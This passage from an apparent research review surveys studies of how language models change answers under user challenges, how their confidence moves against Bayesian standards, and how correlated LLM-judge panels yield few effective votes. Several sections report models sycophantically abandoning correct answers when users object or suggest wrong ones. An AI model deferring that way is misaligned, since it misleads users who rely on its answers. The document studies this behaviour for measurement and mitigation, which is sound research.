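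| Follow-up with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 0.61 |
| Follow-up with the answer only, neutral wording | 16.4% | 31.7% | 0.58 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 0.61 |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 0.59 |

The models switched from wrong answers more often than from right ones in every condition, so when a model kept its answer, that was some evidence the answer was right. The quality of the reasoning also affected whether models switched. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the model's reasoning and the rebuttal in 319 pairs on a 25-point scale. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.9 points higher when the model switched, and the model's own reasoning scored 2.6 points higher when it didn't.

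The flat statement "The answer should be C" persuaded models more often than a full argument did. It persuaded them in 84.5% of all cases, compared with 24.1% for the neutral message that also gave only an answer. The wording had a far larger effect than the reasoning, possibly because models read the flat statement as an instruction.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) compared simply repeating an answer with arguing for it using evidence. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, adding evidence raised the success rate of persuasion toward wrong answers from 32.2% to 40.9% and toward right answers from 78.1% to 85.8%, so it helped both by about the same amount. For seven small open models, evidence was slightly less effective than repetition.

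### What changes without an answer key

Kim and Khashabi used the answer key to pair every wrong answer with a rebuttal supporting the correct one. A user who doesn't know the answer can't do this. On a four-option question, a counter-argument to a wrong answer may support another wrong option, and the model could respond to it quite differently. The figures apply more directly when an LLM judge chooses between two drafts, since any argument against the wrong draft is an argument for the right one.

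The same caution applies to *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026), which suggested a wrong option to models that had answered correctly and the right option to models that had not. GPT-4o abandoned 8.3% of its right answers and corrected 79.9% of its wrong ones, so whether an answer survived the suggestion would separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of at least 0.86. SmolLM3 3B followed every suggestion, right or wrong, so its AUROC would be 0.5. Gemma 3 4B abandoned 49.9% of its right answers but corrected only 35.8% of its wrong ones.

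Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found the same imbalance in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models gave up 62.9% of their right answers when six simulated peers agreed on a wrong answer, and corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers when the peers agreed on the right one. The questions they had got wrong were probably harder, which may explain part of the gap.

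### Designing the re-query

Kim and Khashabi advise users who want to correct a model to start a new session and present the disagreement as an evaluation. Side-by-side presentation raises the confidence score's AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.62, but the models lose fewer right answers. It also makes sense to give both sides' reasoning under labels that don't reveal who wrote which, and to repeat the comparison with the order swapped.

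Putting a message in a user's voice can make it more or less persuasive. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small models factual evidence that supported the right answer. All four models corrected fewer of their mistakes when the evidence was introduced with "I think" than when it was called a reference note. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of mistakes corrected fell from 60.7% to 53.9%. Neutral wording avoids both effects.

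The prompt should also ask the model to work through the question before it decides. Hussain and Nielbo tried five prompts meant to stop models from following wrong peers, all of which required an immediate answer. Prompts that made models keep more right answers also made them reject more right corrections. The strongest published prompt raised the share of right answers kept on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered the share of wrong answers corrected by 15.3 points. Asking the model to reason first improved both measures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer themselves. It did not improve both measures on GPQA or on SimpleQA, a set of factual recall questions.

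Even then, not every model reworks the problem. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed new calculations in 15% of its replies without pressure, and in 70% to 91% under four of six polite challenges. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with calculations ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often replied without showing any work. When the user stated the opposite opinion, 98% of Haiku's replies without work switched sides. Overall, Haiku gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

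Showing a model its earlier working can make it keep wrong answers as well as right ones. When Huang and Zhang placed a full, correct calculation in Sonnet's first answer, Sonnet gave up far fewer right answers than when they supplied only the result. Including a flawed calculation also made Sonnet more likely to keep a wrong answer that the user disputed, though it still corrected 38% to 57% of these. On a fresh set of problems, it was not clear that the working helped Sonnet keep right answers.

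### Training models to accept and resist

Yielding to an argument is sometimes the right response. With Kim and Khashabi's full rebuttals, the break-even rule gives about 60%, so a model that is initially right half the time becomes more accurate after reading them. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) argues that models should learn both to resist and to accept persuasion, and proposes persuasion-balanced training.

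In their method, two small models discuss trivia questions, and the software generates several possible replies at each turn. It scores each reply by whether its answer is right and how many right answers follow from it later in the discussion. Another model trains on pairs of replies to prefer the higher-scoring one. The training data has equal numbers of cases where the model should keep its answer and cases where it should change it.

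| Llama 3.1 70B | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Trained only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced training | 80.4% | 68.7% |

These figures imply that balanced training raised the minimum AUROC of survival from 0.58 to 0.75. For a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers could predict whether the trained model would switch in 96% of cases from only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. Survival in such a model therefore mostly repeats the information in the token probabilities, and would be most useful to people who can't see them.

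Later results are less consistent. Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on both kinds of persuasion and tested it with three rounds of appeals. On safety questions, the share of right answers it gave up fell from 94.2% to 14.0%, while the share of wrong answers it corrected stayed near 70%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it still gave up 73.5% of its right answers, down from 96.7%. A version trained only to resist persuasion gave up 0.7% of its right answers on the safety questions but corrected just 1.2% of its wrong ones, so it would keep nearly every answer when challenged.

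Ma and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to resist a user's unsupported claims and to accept real evidence. Both behaviors improved in 10 of the 16 pairings of model and question set. Qwen3 8B, which resisted pressure best before training, improved on both in only one of the four question sets. When trained only to resist pressure, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to unsupported claims 32.9 points less often on a fact-checking set, but it also corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often when shown the evidence.

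## Does confidence after a challenge move as the evidence warrants?

A challenge can greatly lower a model's confidence without changing its answer. Testers can use probability theory to calculate how much a given piece of advice should change the model's confidence, then check whether the actual change was too large or too small.

### How far advice should move confidence

Suppose a question has two options, a model is 75% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. If the model's answer is right, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If the model's answer is wrong, the adviser is right, which happens 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

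P(right | contrary advice) = (0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.5625

The model's confidence should fall from 75% to 56%, and it should keep its answer. If the adviser agrees with the model, confidence should rise to 87.5%. The rule is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Advice from a source with accuracy r then adds or subtracts the same amount at any starting confidence:

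log-odds after = log-odds before ± log(r / (1 − r))

An adviser who is right half the time adds no information, and a model should switch to an adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. "Are you sure?" comes with no stated accuracy. If people ask it equally often after right and wrong answers, it is not evidence of a mistake and confidence should not change, but if they ask mainly when they have spotted a mistake, some drop is reasonable.

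Under this rule, if every answer is challenged with contrary advice that is 70% accurate, a perfect Bayesian's confidence falls from 95% to 89%, from 75% to 56% and from 60% to 39%. The order of the answers stays the same, and so does the AUROC. Adversarial re-querying can therefore improve discrimination only if confidence in wrong answers falls further than confidence in right answers that started at the same level, for instance because the model reworks the problem and finds its error.

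### Advice for and against a model's answer

Kumaran and colleagues compared real models with this standard. In their main test, a model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice. A second prompt then presented advice from another LLM, which the researchers had invented, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the model's choice, contradicted it or was blank. The prompt also either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Because a model has access only to the text in its prompt, the researchers could hide its earlier answer from it, which they could not do with a person.

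Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 conditions. It changed its answer less often when its initial answer was visible. With that answer visible, it never changed after blank or supporting advice. After contrary advice, it changed in 39.2% of cases with the initial answer visible and in 85.0% with it hidden.

The researchers also divided each observed change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule prescribes, so the ideal ratio is 1. The ratios in the table come from trials with the answer hidden. The last two columns show final confidence minus the Bayesian value.

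| Model | Confidence gained from seeing its own answer | Ratio for contrary advice | Ratio for supporting advice | Gap after contrary advice, answer hidden | Gap after contrary advice, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.21 | 2.58 | 1.10 | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.20 | 3.40 | 1.26 | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | +0.14 | 2.44 | 1.08 | −0.31 | −0.25 |

All three models became more confident when they saw their own answer. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it and nearly the right weight to advice that supported it. Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone doesn't explain this pattern, because a model that tended to follow any advice would have given too much weight to both kinds.

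In the worked example, contrary advice should lower a model's confidence from 75% to 56%, a drop of 19 points. At Gemma 3 12B's average ratio of 2.58, the drop is 48 points, so confidence ends at 27% and the model switches. If its first answer is visible, its confidence rises by about 21 points and its ratio for contrary advice is 2.0, so it ends just under 60%. This is close to the correct 56% only because the two biases, both large, nearly cancel out. The gap of +0.01 for Gemma 3 27B probably has the same explanation.

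When the model can see its answer and nobody disagrees, only the boost from seeing it applies, and the model looks stubborn. It gives way too easily when the answer is hidden and the adviser disagrees, because then it only overreacts to the disagreement. GPT-4o overreacted so strongly that hiding the answer made little difference. It changed its mind after contrary advice in 83.8% of cases when the answer was visible and 87.9% when it was hidden.

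Gemma 3 12B took the adviser's stated accuracy into account but switched answers far too readily. With its initial answer hidden, it usually switched unless its initial confidence exceeded 77% for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 92% for one with 60% and 96% for one with 70%. By Bayes' rule, each threshold should equal the adviser's accuracy.

OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, also stuck more often with an answer it could see. After contrary advice, it changed its answer in 36.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 81.8% when it was hidden. The researchers could not measure its confidence because its token probabilities were not available. The pattern did not extend to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which was tested on divisibility by eight because it scored near chance on latitudes. This model changed its answer more often after supporting advice (47.2%) than after contrary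 advice (33.7%), so it was not following the advice in any sensible way.

Seeing an answer gave no boost when the prompt attributed it to another LLM. Gemma 3 12B then changed the answer about equally often whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%), so a tester can remove the boost by attributing the model's answer to another LLM. But the model would still overreact to contrary advice, and without the boost to offset this, it might abandon right answers more often.

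### Who gives the advice and how reliable they are

Some smaller models barely respond to a source's stated reliability. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to four-option questions and estimated each answer's probability from hundreds of samples. The models could reason before answering. In one test, the prompt gave the source's accuracy, r, so the log-odds of the hinted answer should change by log(3r / (1 − r)). This change is zero at 25% accuracy, the level of random guessing, and negative below it.

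Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt described the source as 25% or 0% accurate. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift in log-odds by 5.89, but the increase was only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Hints from a dog raised the suggested answer's log-odds by at least 2 on average, enough to take an option from 25% to about 71%. Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised them by 0.44, enough to take the same option to 34%. These models have only about 2 billion parameters, so larger models may not err by the same amount.

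It also matters whether the advice comes from the user. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measured this on tasks such as moral judgments and predicting how a conversation will end. They asked each model how likely an outcome was, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. From these answers they calculated how confident the model should be after seeing the evidence, and compared that with the confidence it then stated. This method tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, and needs no answer key.

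The researchers then added that either a named person or the user ("I") believed the outcome would occur. In all six models with reported results, the user's belief moved the estimate further than the same belief from a third person. The extra shift was about 0.07 in log-odds for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B. Those shifts would raise an estimate of 75% to 76% for Haiku and 91% for Llama.

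Sycophancy increased the distance from the Bayesian figure when a model had already reacted too strongly to the evidence, but usually reduced it when the model had reacted too weakly. This is almost a matter of arithmetic, since an upward push helps when the starting point is too low. A final confidence near the right value is therefore poor evidence of sound updating.

How far confidence moves after a challenge could still be informative if some answers rest on firmer evidence than others. For example, 64 heads in 100 coin flips and 7 heads in 11 both suggest a rate of about 64%, but a few new flips should move the second estimate more. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested models on such problems. In five of six models, estimates that started equal diverged by factors of 1.6 to 2.5 after the same sixteen observations, but the estimate based on less evidence did not always move more.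 Rewording the question without changing the Bayesian answer also changed whether a rate given in the prompt was treated as fixed or as equivalent to 54 observations. How far a model's confidence moves may therefore depend on the form of the evidence as much as on its strength.

### Answers move when the user supplies one

The advice in these experiments always named an answer, but many real challenges don't. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the user's action, such as asking again, agreeing or objecting, from any answer string in the message. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions, of which it first got 119 right and 81 wrong.

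| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| Agrees and asks again | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
| Objects without an alternative | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
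| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

Adding an objection to a message that already contained the right answer made little difference. An objection alone mostly turned right answers into wrong ones. The difference between supplying the right answer and only re-asking held across models. In twelve combinations of seven models and three question sets, supplying the right answer corrected 48 to 116 answers out of 200, while re-asking corrected 0 to 11.

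Errors that remained after the model was asked once more were very hard to correct with messages that didn't contain an answer. All 81 of Qwen's errors remained after the first re-ask. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a fresh chat corrected none. Messages containing the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the message. In preregistered replications on four models, every message without an answer corrected fewer than 15% of such errors by the main scoring method.

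Part of this result comes from the study's design. The re-ask told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, which encourages repetition. Still, a plain "Again, briefly" led to only four corrections. The models also used greedy decoding, so a fresh chat should produce nearly the same answer anyway. Most importantly, the tests of persistent errors did not ask for reasoning. In *Room to Reconsider*, when models could write a long reply, they corrected many more errors after a challenge that named no answer. Tran's result is therefore best read as a warning about short replies to factual questions.

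Real evidence helped mainly when it contained the answer. Across four models, one retrieved sentence with the answer corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors, while a sentence without it corrected 2% to 12%. Sentences without the answer also cut accuracy to between 30% and 78% on answers that had been right until then. A user who doesn't know the answer can't choose the helpful sentence and may well supply a harmful one.

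Letting the model abstain gave a modest signal of which answers were wrong. When Tran allowed Qwen to abstain, it did so on 94% of the persistent errors and on 62% of the right answers that had survived a re-ask. Using abstention to separate these two groups gives an AUROC of 0.66, but a user who discarded every answer on which Qwen abstained would lose most of the right ones.

### Four confidence signals on one conversation

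Tran also recorded four signals for the same conversations: verbalized confidence, the average token probability of the answer, P(True), and a probe. The probe is a simple classifier that Tran trained on the model's internal states to recognise correct first answers and then left unchanged. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on the trivia questions.

| Signal | Change after re-asking | Change after an objection with a wrong answer | Change after an objection with the right answer | AUROC before and after the wrong suggestion |
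|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.15 | 0.56 → 0.73 |
| Token probability | +0.14 | +0.02 | +0.09 | 0.85 → 0.63 |
| Probe | +0.15 | −0.03 | +0.17 | 0.85 → 0.65 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | −0.26 | 0.00 | 0.85 → 0.86 |

Re-asking a question provides no new evidence, so confidence shouldn't change, but only P(True) stayed the same. Verbalized confidence fell even when the user supplied the right answer and accuracy rose from 59.5% to 84.5%. Token probability rose on re-asking, possibly because an answer is easier for a model to generate when it is already in the conversation.

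P(True) was also the most useful signal after a wrong suggestion. When Qwen gave up a right answer for a wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average, which means the model repeated the user's answer while giving it a low probability of being true. A tester using token probability would have missed much of this, because that measure's AUROC fell to 0.63.

After the wrong suggestion, calibration error rose from 0.23 to 0.41 for token probability and fell from 0.50 to 0.38 for verbalized confidence. The fall was hardly an improvement, because Qwen's stated confidence remained far too low. It averaged 28% before the suggestion, when accuracy was 59%, and 10% afterward, when accuracy was 44%.

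These figures describe one model on one question set, and other models differed in detail:

- Verbalized confidence fell after every main type of message only in Qwen2.5-7B. In Phi-4 it rose.
- Token probability rose after re-asking in three of four other models, but not in Mistral 7B.
- P(True) stayed within 0.03 of its starting point in those four models.
- The probe rose on answers that stayed wrong, even on questions outside its training data, in Qwen2.5-7B and more weakly in Llama 3 8B. This did not hold reliably in the other four models that Tran tested in this way.

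The comparison was also exploratory, since neither hypothesis Tran preregistered for the pilot succeeded. The disagreement between signals does carry over, so a tester can't infer from a drop in one signal after a challenge what another would show, and has to check the particular signal on the particular model.

### Reasoning models under repeated pressure

Long reasoning might be expected to give a model a better sense of which answers to defend. Li and colleagues examined this in their test of eight successive challenges. They calculated confidence from the tokens of a fixed closing sentence, "The correct answer: X":

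confidence = exp(average log-probability of those tokens)

This confidence score barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.57. It averaged 93.5% and ranged only from 75% to 100%. The model abandoned 9.3% of its right answers in the lowest-confidence third and 6.2% in the highest-confidence third. With 193 questions in each group, the difference is about 18 answers versus 12, which could easily be chance. The results appear to come from GPT-5.1 alone, so they don't show that confidence fails in all nine models.

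Li and colleagues attribute the high scores to long reasoning, which they say makes a model overconfident. A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that the formula averages the answer with four fixed words that the model is almost certain to write, which raises the score. If those four tokens have probabilities close to 1, an answer letter with a probability of 0.70 gets a score of 0.93. The high average is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence. The low AUROC is harder to explain this way, because averaging in the fixed words would leave the order of the answers almost unchanged.

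The researchers also inserted the scores into the conversation, hoping the model would defend its more confident answers. Average accuracy over the eight rounds was 98.3% with these scores, 98.5% with none and 98.9% with random numbers. The differences are tiny, and there is no sign that the model used the real scores.

### Adjusting a score for the user's suggestion

If a user's suggestion distorts confidence in a regular way, a tester can try to correct for it afterwards. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, did this by extending Platt scaling, a standard method for turning a raw score Z into a probability P. With some labelled answers, the tester fits two numbers, α and β, so that

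log(P / (1 − P)) = αZ + β

Their method, SyRoUP, lets both numbers depend on the kind of suggestion the user made:

log(P / (1 − P)) = (α + aᵢ)Z + (β + bᵢ)

Here i indicates whether the model received no suggestion, a suggestion without stated confidence, one with low confidence ("about 20% sure") or one with high confidence ("about 80% sure"). Two answers with the same token probability can then get different confidence scores. If suggestions made with 80% confidence are usually right and the model tends to follow them, an answer after such a suggestion should get a higher score than an answer after a low-confidence one.

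The researchers simulated the users and tested SyRoUP on predicting how conversations end. They measured the Brier skill score, the percentage by which a method lowers the Brier score compared with giving every answer the average accuracy. When the users' stated confidence matched how often they were right, SyRoUP raised the skill score of token probability from −0.6% to 5.0% and that of verbalized confidence from 1.0% to 2.2%. When the users' confidence did not match their accuracy, token probability gained almost nothing (from −0.1% to 0.2%) and verbalized confidence got worse (from 0.9% to 0.1%).

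On reasoning and exam questions, the benefit depended on how often the users' suggestions were right. The skill score of token probability rose from 2.0% to 13.1% when every suggestion was right, but only from 6.5% to 7.3% when every suggestion was wrong. The method seems to work largely by learning how much to trust a group of users, so a tester would have to refit it for users who are right more or less often.

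SyRoUP also doesn't account for whether the model's final answer matches the suggestion, so an answer the model kept against the user's advice gets the same adjustment as one it copied from the user. Within each kind of suggestion, the method normally leaves the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged, so it can't identify the cases where the model wrongly adopted the user's suggestion.

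## How many independent opinions does a panel of models hold?

In a panel vote, several models answer the same question separately, and the confidence score is the share of them that gave the winning answer. No one challenges their answers, so deference to a user can't distort the vote. Such panels are common in current research. For example, *AURA-EVAL* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) has three LLM judges label whether an AI agent acted safely, and leaves items without a majority out of its main results. How much confidence a majority deserves depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes.

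### What correlation does to a majority

The mathematical case for panels is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose there are two options, and an odd number n of voters who err independently and are each right with probability p. The chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine and 98% with 25. As with repeated samples, extra votes make the majority worse if each voter is usually wrong.

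Independence is the doubtful assumption. To check it, a tester writes down 1 for each item a judge gets wrong and 0 for each item it gets right, then computes the correlation between the records of every pair of judges. A formula from survey statistics turns the mean correlation ρ into an effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Averaging n votes with mean correlation ρ reduces variance only as much as averaging n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391 therefore have 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. As the panel grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be equivalent to no more than 2.56 independent votes.

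The effective number of votes doesn't directly give the panel's accuracy. To estimate accuracy, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses a beta-binomial model, in which some items are easier than others for every judge. The table applies this model to nine judges that are each right 70% of the time on average.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.391 |
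|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 90% | 74% |
| All nine right | 4% | 32% |
| All nine wrong | 0.002% | 4% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are right | 99.95% | 89% |

Correlated judges are unanimous far more often, but their unanimity is much weaker evidence.

Yang and colleagues tested the model on repeated votes from a single judge. Its predictions of majority accuracy were typically off by less than one percentage point, compared with eight or nine points for predictions that assumed independence. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, Qwen3 judges' errors had a correlation of at least 0.94 across samples, so five votes from one such judge were worth at most 1.05 independent votes. Panels of different models also did worse than independent voters would have.

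### Nine judges on four tests

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between nine judges from seven model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In two test sets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three sets, and their majority label counted as the right answer. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of the three, split equally between low, medium and high human disagreement. In a fourth set, RewardBench, the judges picked the better of two replies.

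| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel majority right | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge right | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, a difference well within chance. Five judges supplied 1.96 effective votes on that set, and the other four added just 0.22. Removing any one of six of the nine judges raised the panel's accuracy, with the largest gain, 1.3 points, coming from the removal of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

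A user without an answer key can't know which judge is best, and the best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. Picking a judge at random on MNLI would have given an average accuracy of 67.5%, so the panel was still 4.5 points more accurate than a random pick.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Dawid–Skene, a method that estimates each judge's error rates without an answer key, raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5% but lowered it on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy, which requires an answer key, gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. Weights chosen to offset the correlations gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI. If all the judges choose the same wrong answer, no set of positive weights can produce the right one.

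The correlation hardly moved when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or raised the temperature. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation, which lowered the effective votes on MNLI to 1.94 and accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli applied each change to all nine judges at once, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if every judge had a different prompt.

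### Comparison with human votes

People's errors were less correlated than the models'. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item, which gave 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. By the formula, these figures imply correlations of 0.08 to 0.16, less than half the models' correlations. The calculation treats annotators as interchangeable, so it doesn't describe a fixed group of ten people.

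Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the comparison to 32 judges on the same three sets. The larger panel still made only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also asked how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, which matters when a question has no single right answer. If 60 of 100 people choose one label and 40 another, a good panel should split in about the same way. The average squared gap between the panel's shares and the human shares is E, and the expected gap for m randomly chosen people is J/m, where J measures how much people disagree. The panel is therefore worth

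m = J / E

people. By this measure, the 32 judges were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people, and the researchers project that doubling the panel would add at most 0.12. Another measure, which compares only how varied the errors are, gave 4.2 to 6.5 people. The answer depends on the use, but all three measures fall far below 32.

### What a unanimous verdict is worth

Even a panel with two effective votes can give a useful confidence score. The table groups Kohli's MNLI items by the number of judges that chose the winning label.

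| Judges behind the winning label | Share of the vote | Items | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 319 | 91% |
| 8 | 89% | 178 | 79% |
| 7 | 78% | 159 | 65% |
| 6 | 67% | 176 | 61% |
| 5 or fewer | 56% or less | 168 | 47% |

Larger majorities were right more often. Used as a confidence score, the winning share of the vote has an AUROC of about 0.72 and an expected calibration error of about 0.09 on these counts. It overstates accuracy, mostly by 5 to 13 points, but is far more reliable than the jury theorem, which assumes that judges err independently. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would be wrong in about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts, while the real judges were wrong in 9.1%.

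A user who accepted only unanimous verdicts would keep 32% of the items and cut the error rate from 28% to 9%. The remaining errors are the hardest to find because no judge dissents. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong label. But 36 of the 51 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer, so some of these "errors" are reasonable minority readings.

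Unanimity was more reliable on an easier task. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), seven models, each with three prompts, checked whether Amazon product descriptions supported facts such as a laptop stand's color. The 21 judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. An expert reviewed 400 verdicts that matched the software's original label, and overturned none of the 100 unanimous ones and 12 of the 300 others. Finding no errors in 100 verdicts is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, and the original label was extra evidence for every verdict the expert reviewed.

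Models can also agree with one another more than they agree with experts, so high agreement among them doesn't by itself show that they are accurate. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled 100 excerpts from maths tutoring sessions according to what had gone wrong for the student. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of such agreement, is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Pairs of models had kappas of 0.76 to 0.78, but each model's kappa with the experts' agreed labels was 0.52 to 0.60. The models also agreed with one another more than the two human raters did before discussing their differences.

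### Panels that beat their members

Early work on panels was encouraging. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) at checking whether an answer contained the same information as a reference answer. On one question set, the panel's kappa with human judgments was 0.763, compared with 0.749 for its best member and 0.627 for GPT-4. The panel beat all its members on two of three sets, though by no more than 0.014, and cost less than a seventh as much to run as GPT-4.

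GPT-4's weak result was partly due to the prompt. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, its kappa rose to 0.725. The number of voters therefore explains less of the panel's lead over GPT-4 than it first appears. The panel's small lead over its own members is a fairer estimate of what voting added.

In the Amazon study, the panel beat every individual judge. It agreed with the final labels 95.0% of the time, but 86% of those labels had never been checked by a human. The software had accepted them because the panel agreed with the original label, so the figure is partly circular. Using different models seemed to help more than using different prompts. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

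Choosing judges that complement each other may also help. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of them with weaker judges whose errors overlapped less with the rest. The panels' errors became 25% to 56% more varied, and their accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Li, Yu and Li chose and tested the panels on the same items, so part of this small gain in accuracy may be luck.

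### Measuring shared preferences with controlled edits

LLM judges often favor answers that are longer or better formatted. If they all do, they will agree on a well-presented bad answer, and the agreement will look just like agreement on quality. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that scores alone can't always separate the two. In their simplest case, the judges' scores for an item are

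x = uq + vc

where x lists the scores, q is the quality of the item, c is its surface appeal, and u and v describe how strongly each judge responds to each. If quality and surface appeal vary independently and to the same degree, exchanging their roles produces exactly the same pattern of scores. Even unlimited data would not show which is which.

VoirDire gets the missing information by having the same judges score an item before and after an edit that changes only its surface, such as adding headings or removing repetition. Suppose three judges give an answer 6, 6 and 7, then 8, 8 and 7 after someone adds headings. The content is the same, so the two-point rises measure the first two judges' bias toward headings.

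The software collects these changes, Δ, over many items and averages the products ΔΔᵀ into a matrix G, which records how far each judge's scores move and which judges move together. It first shrinks the part of each set of scores that resembles the effect of the edits:

x̃ = x − αGx/λ

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of G, and α sets how much to remove, from nothing at 0 to all of the most sensitive pattern at 1. The software then chooses weights w for the judges that make

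Var(w · x̃) / (wᵀGw + ρ|w|²)

as large as possible, where ρ is now a constant that limits extreme weights. The numerator favors weights that still distinguish between items, and the denominator penalises those that respond to edits.

Shin and Sala tested the method on 12 datasets with 11 or 20 small open models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters). On six sets with yes-or-no labels or pairwise preferences, it was on average 2.2 points more accurate than the best rival way of combining the same votes. The largest gain was 5.3 points, but a rival method was more accurate on a set of possibly toxic comments. On six sets with numerical scores, the average error fell by 7.4%. The method still needs some human labels, because Shin and Sala used a labelled 10% to 15% of each dataset to choose the edits and settings.

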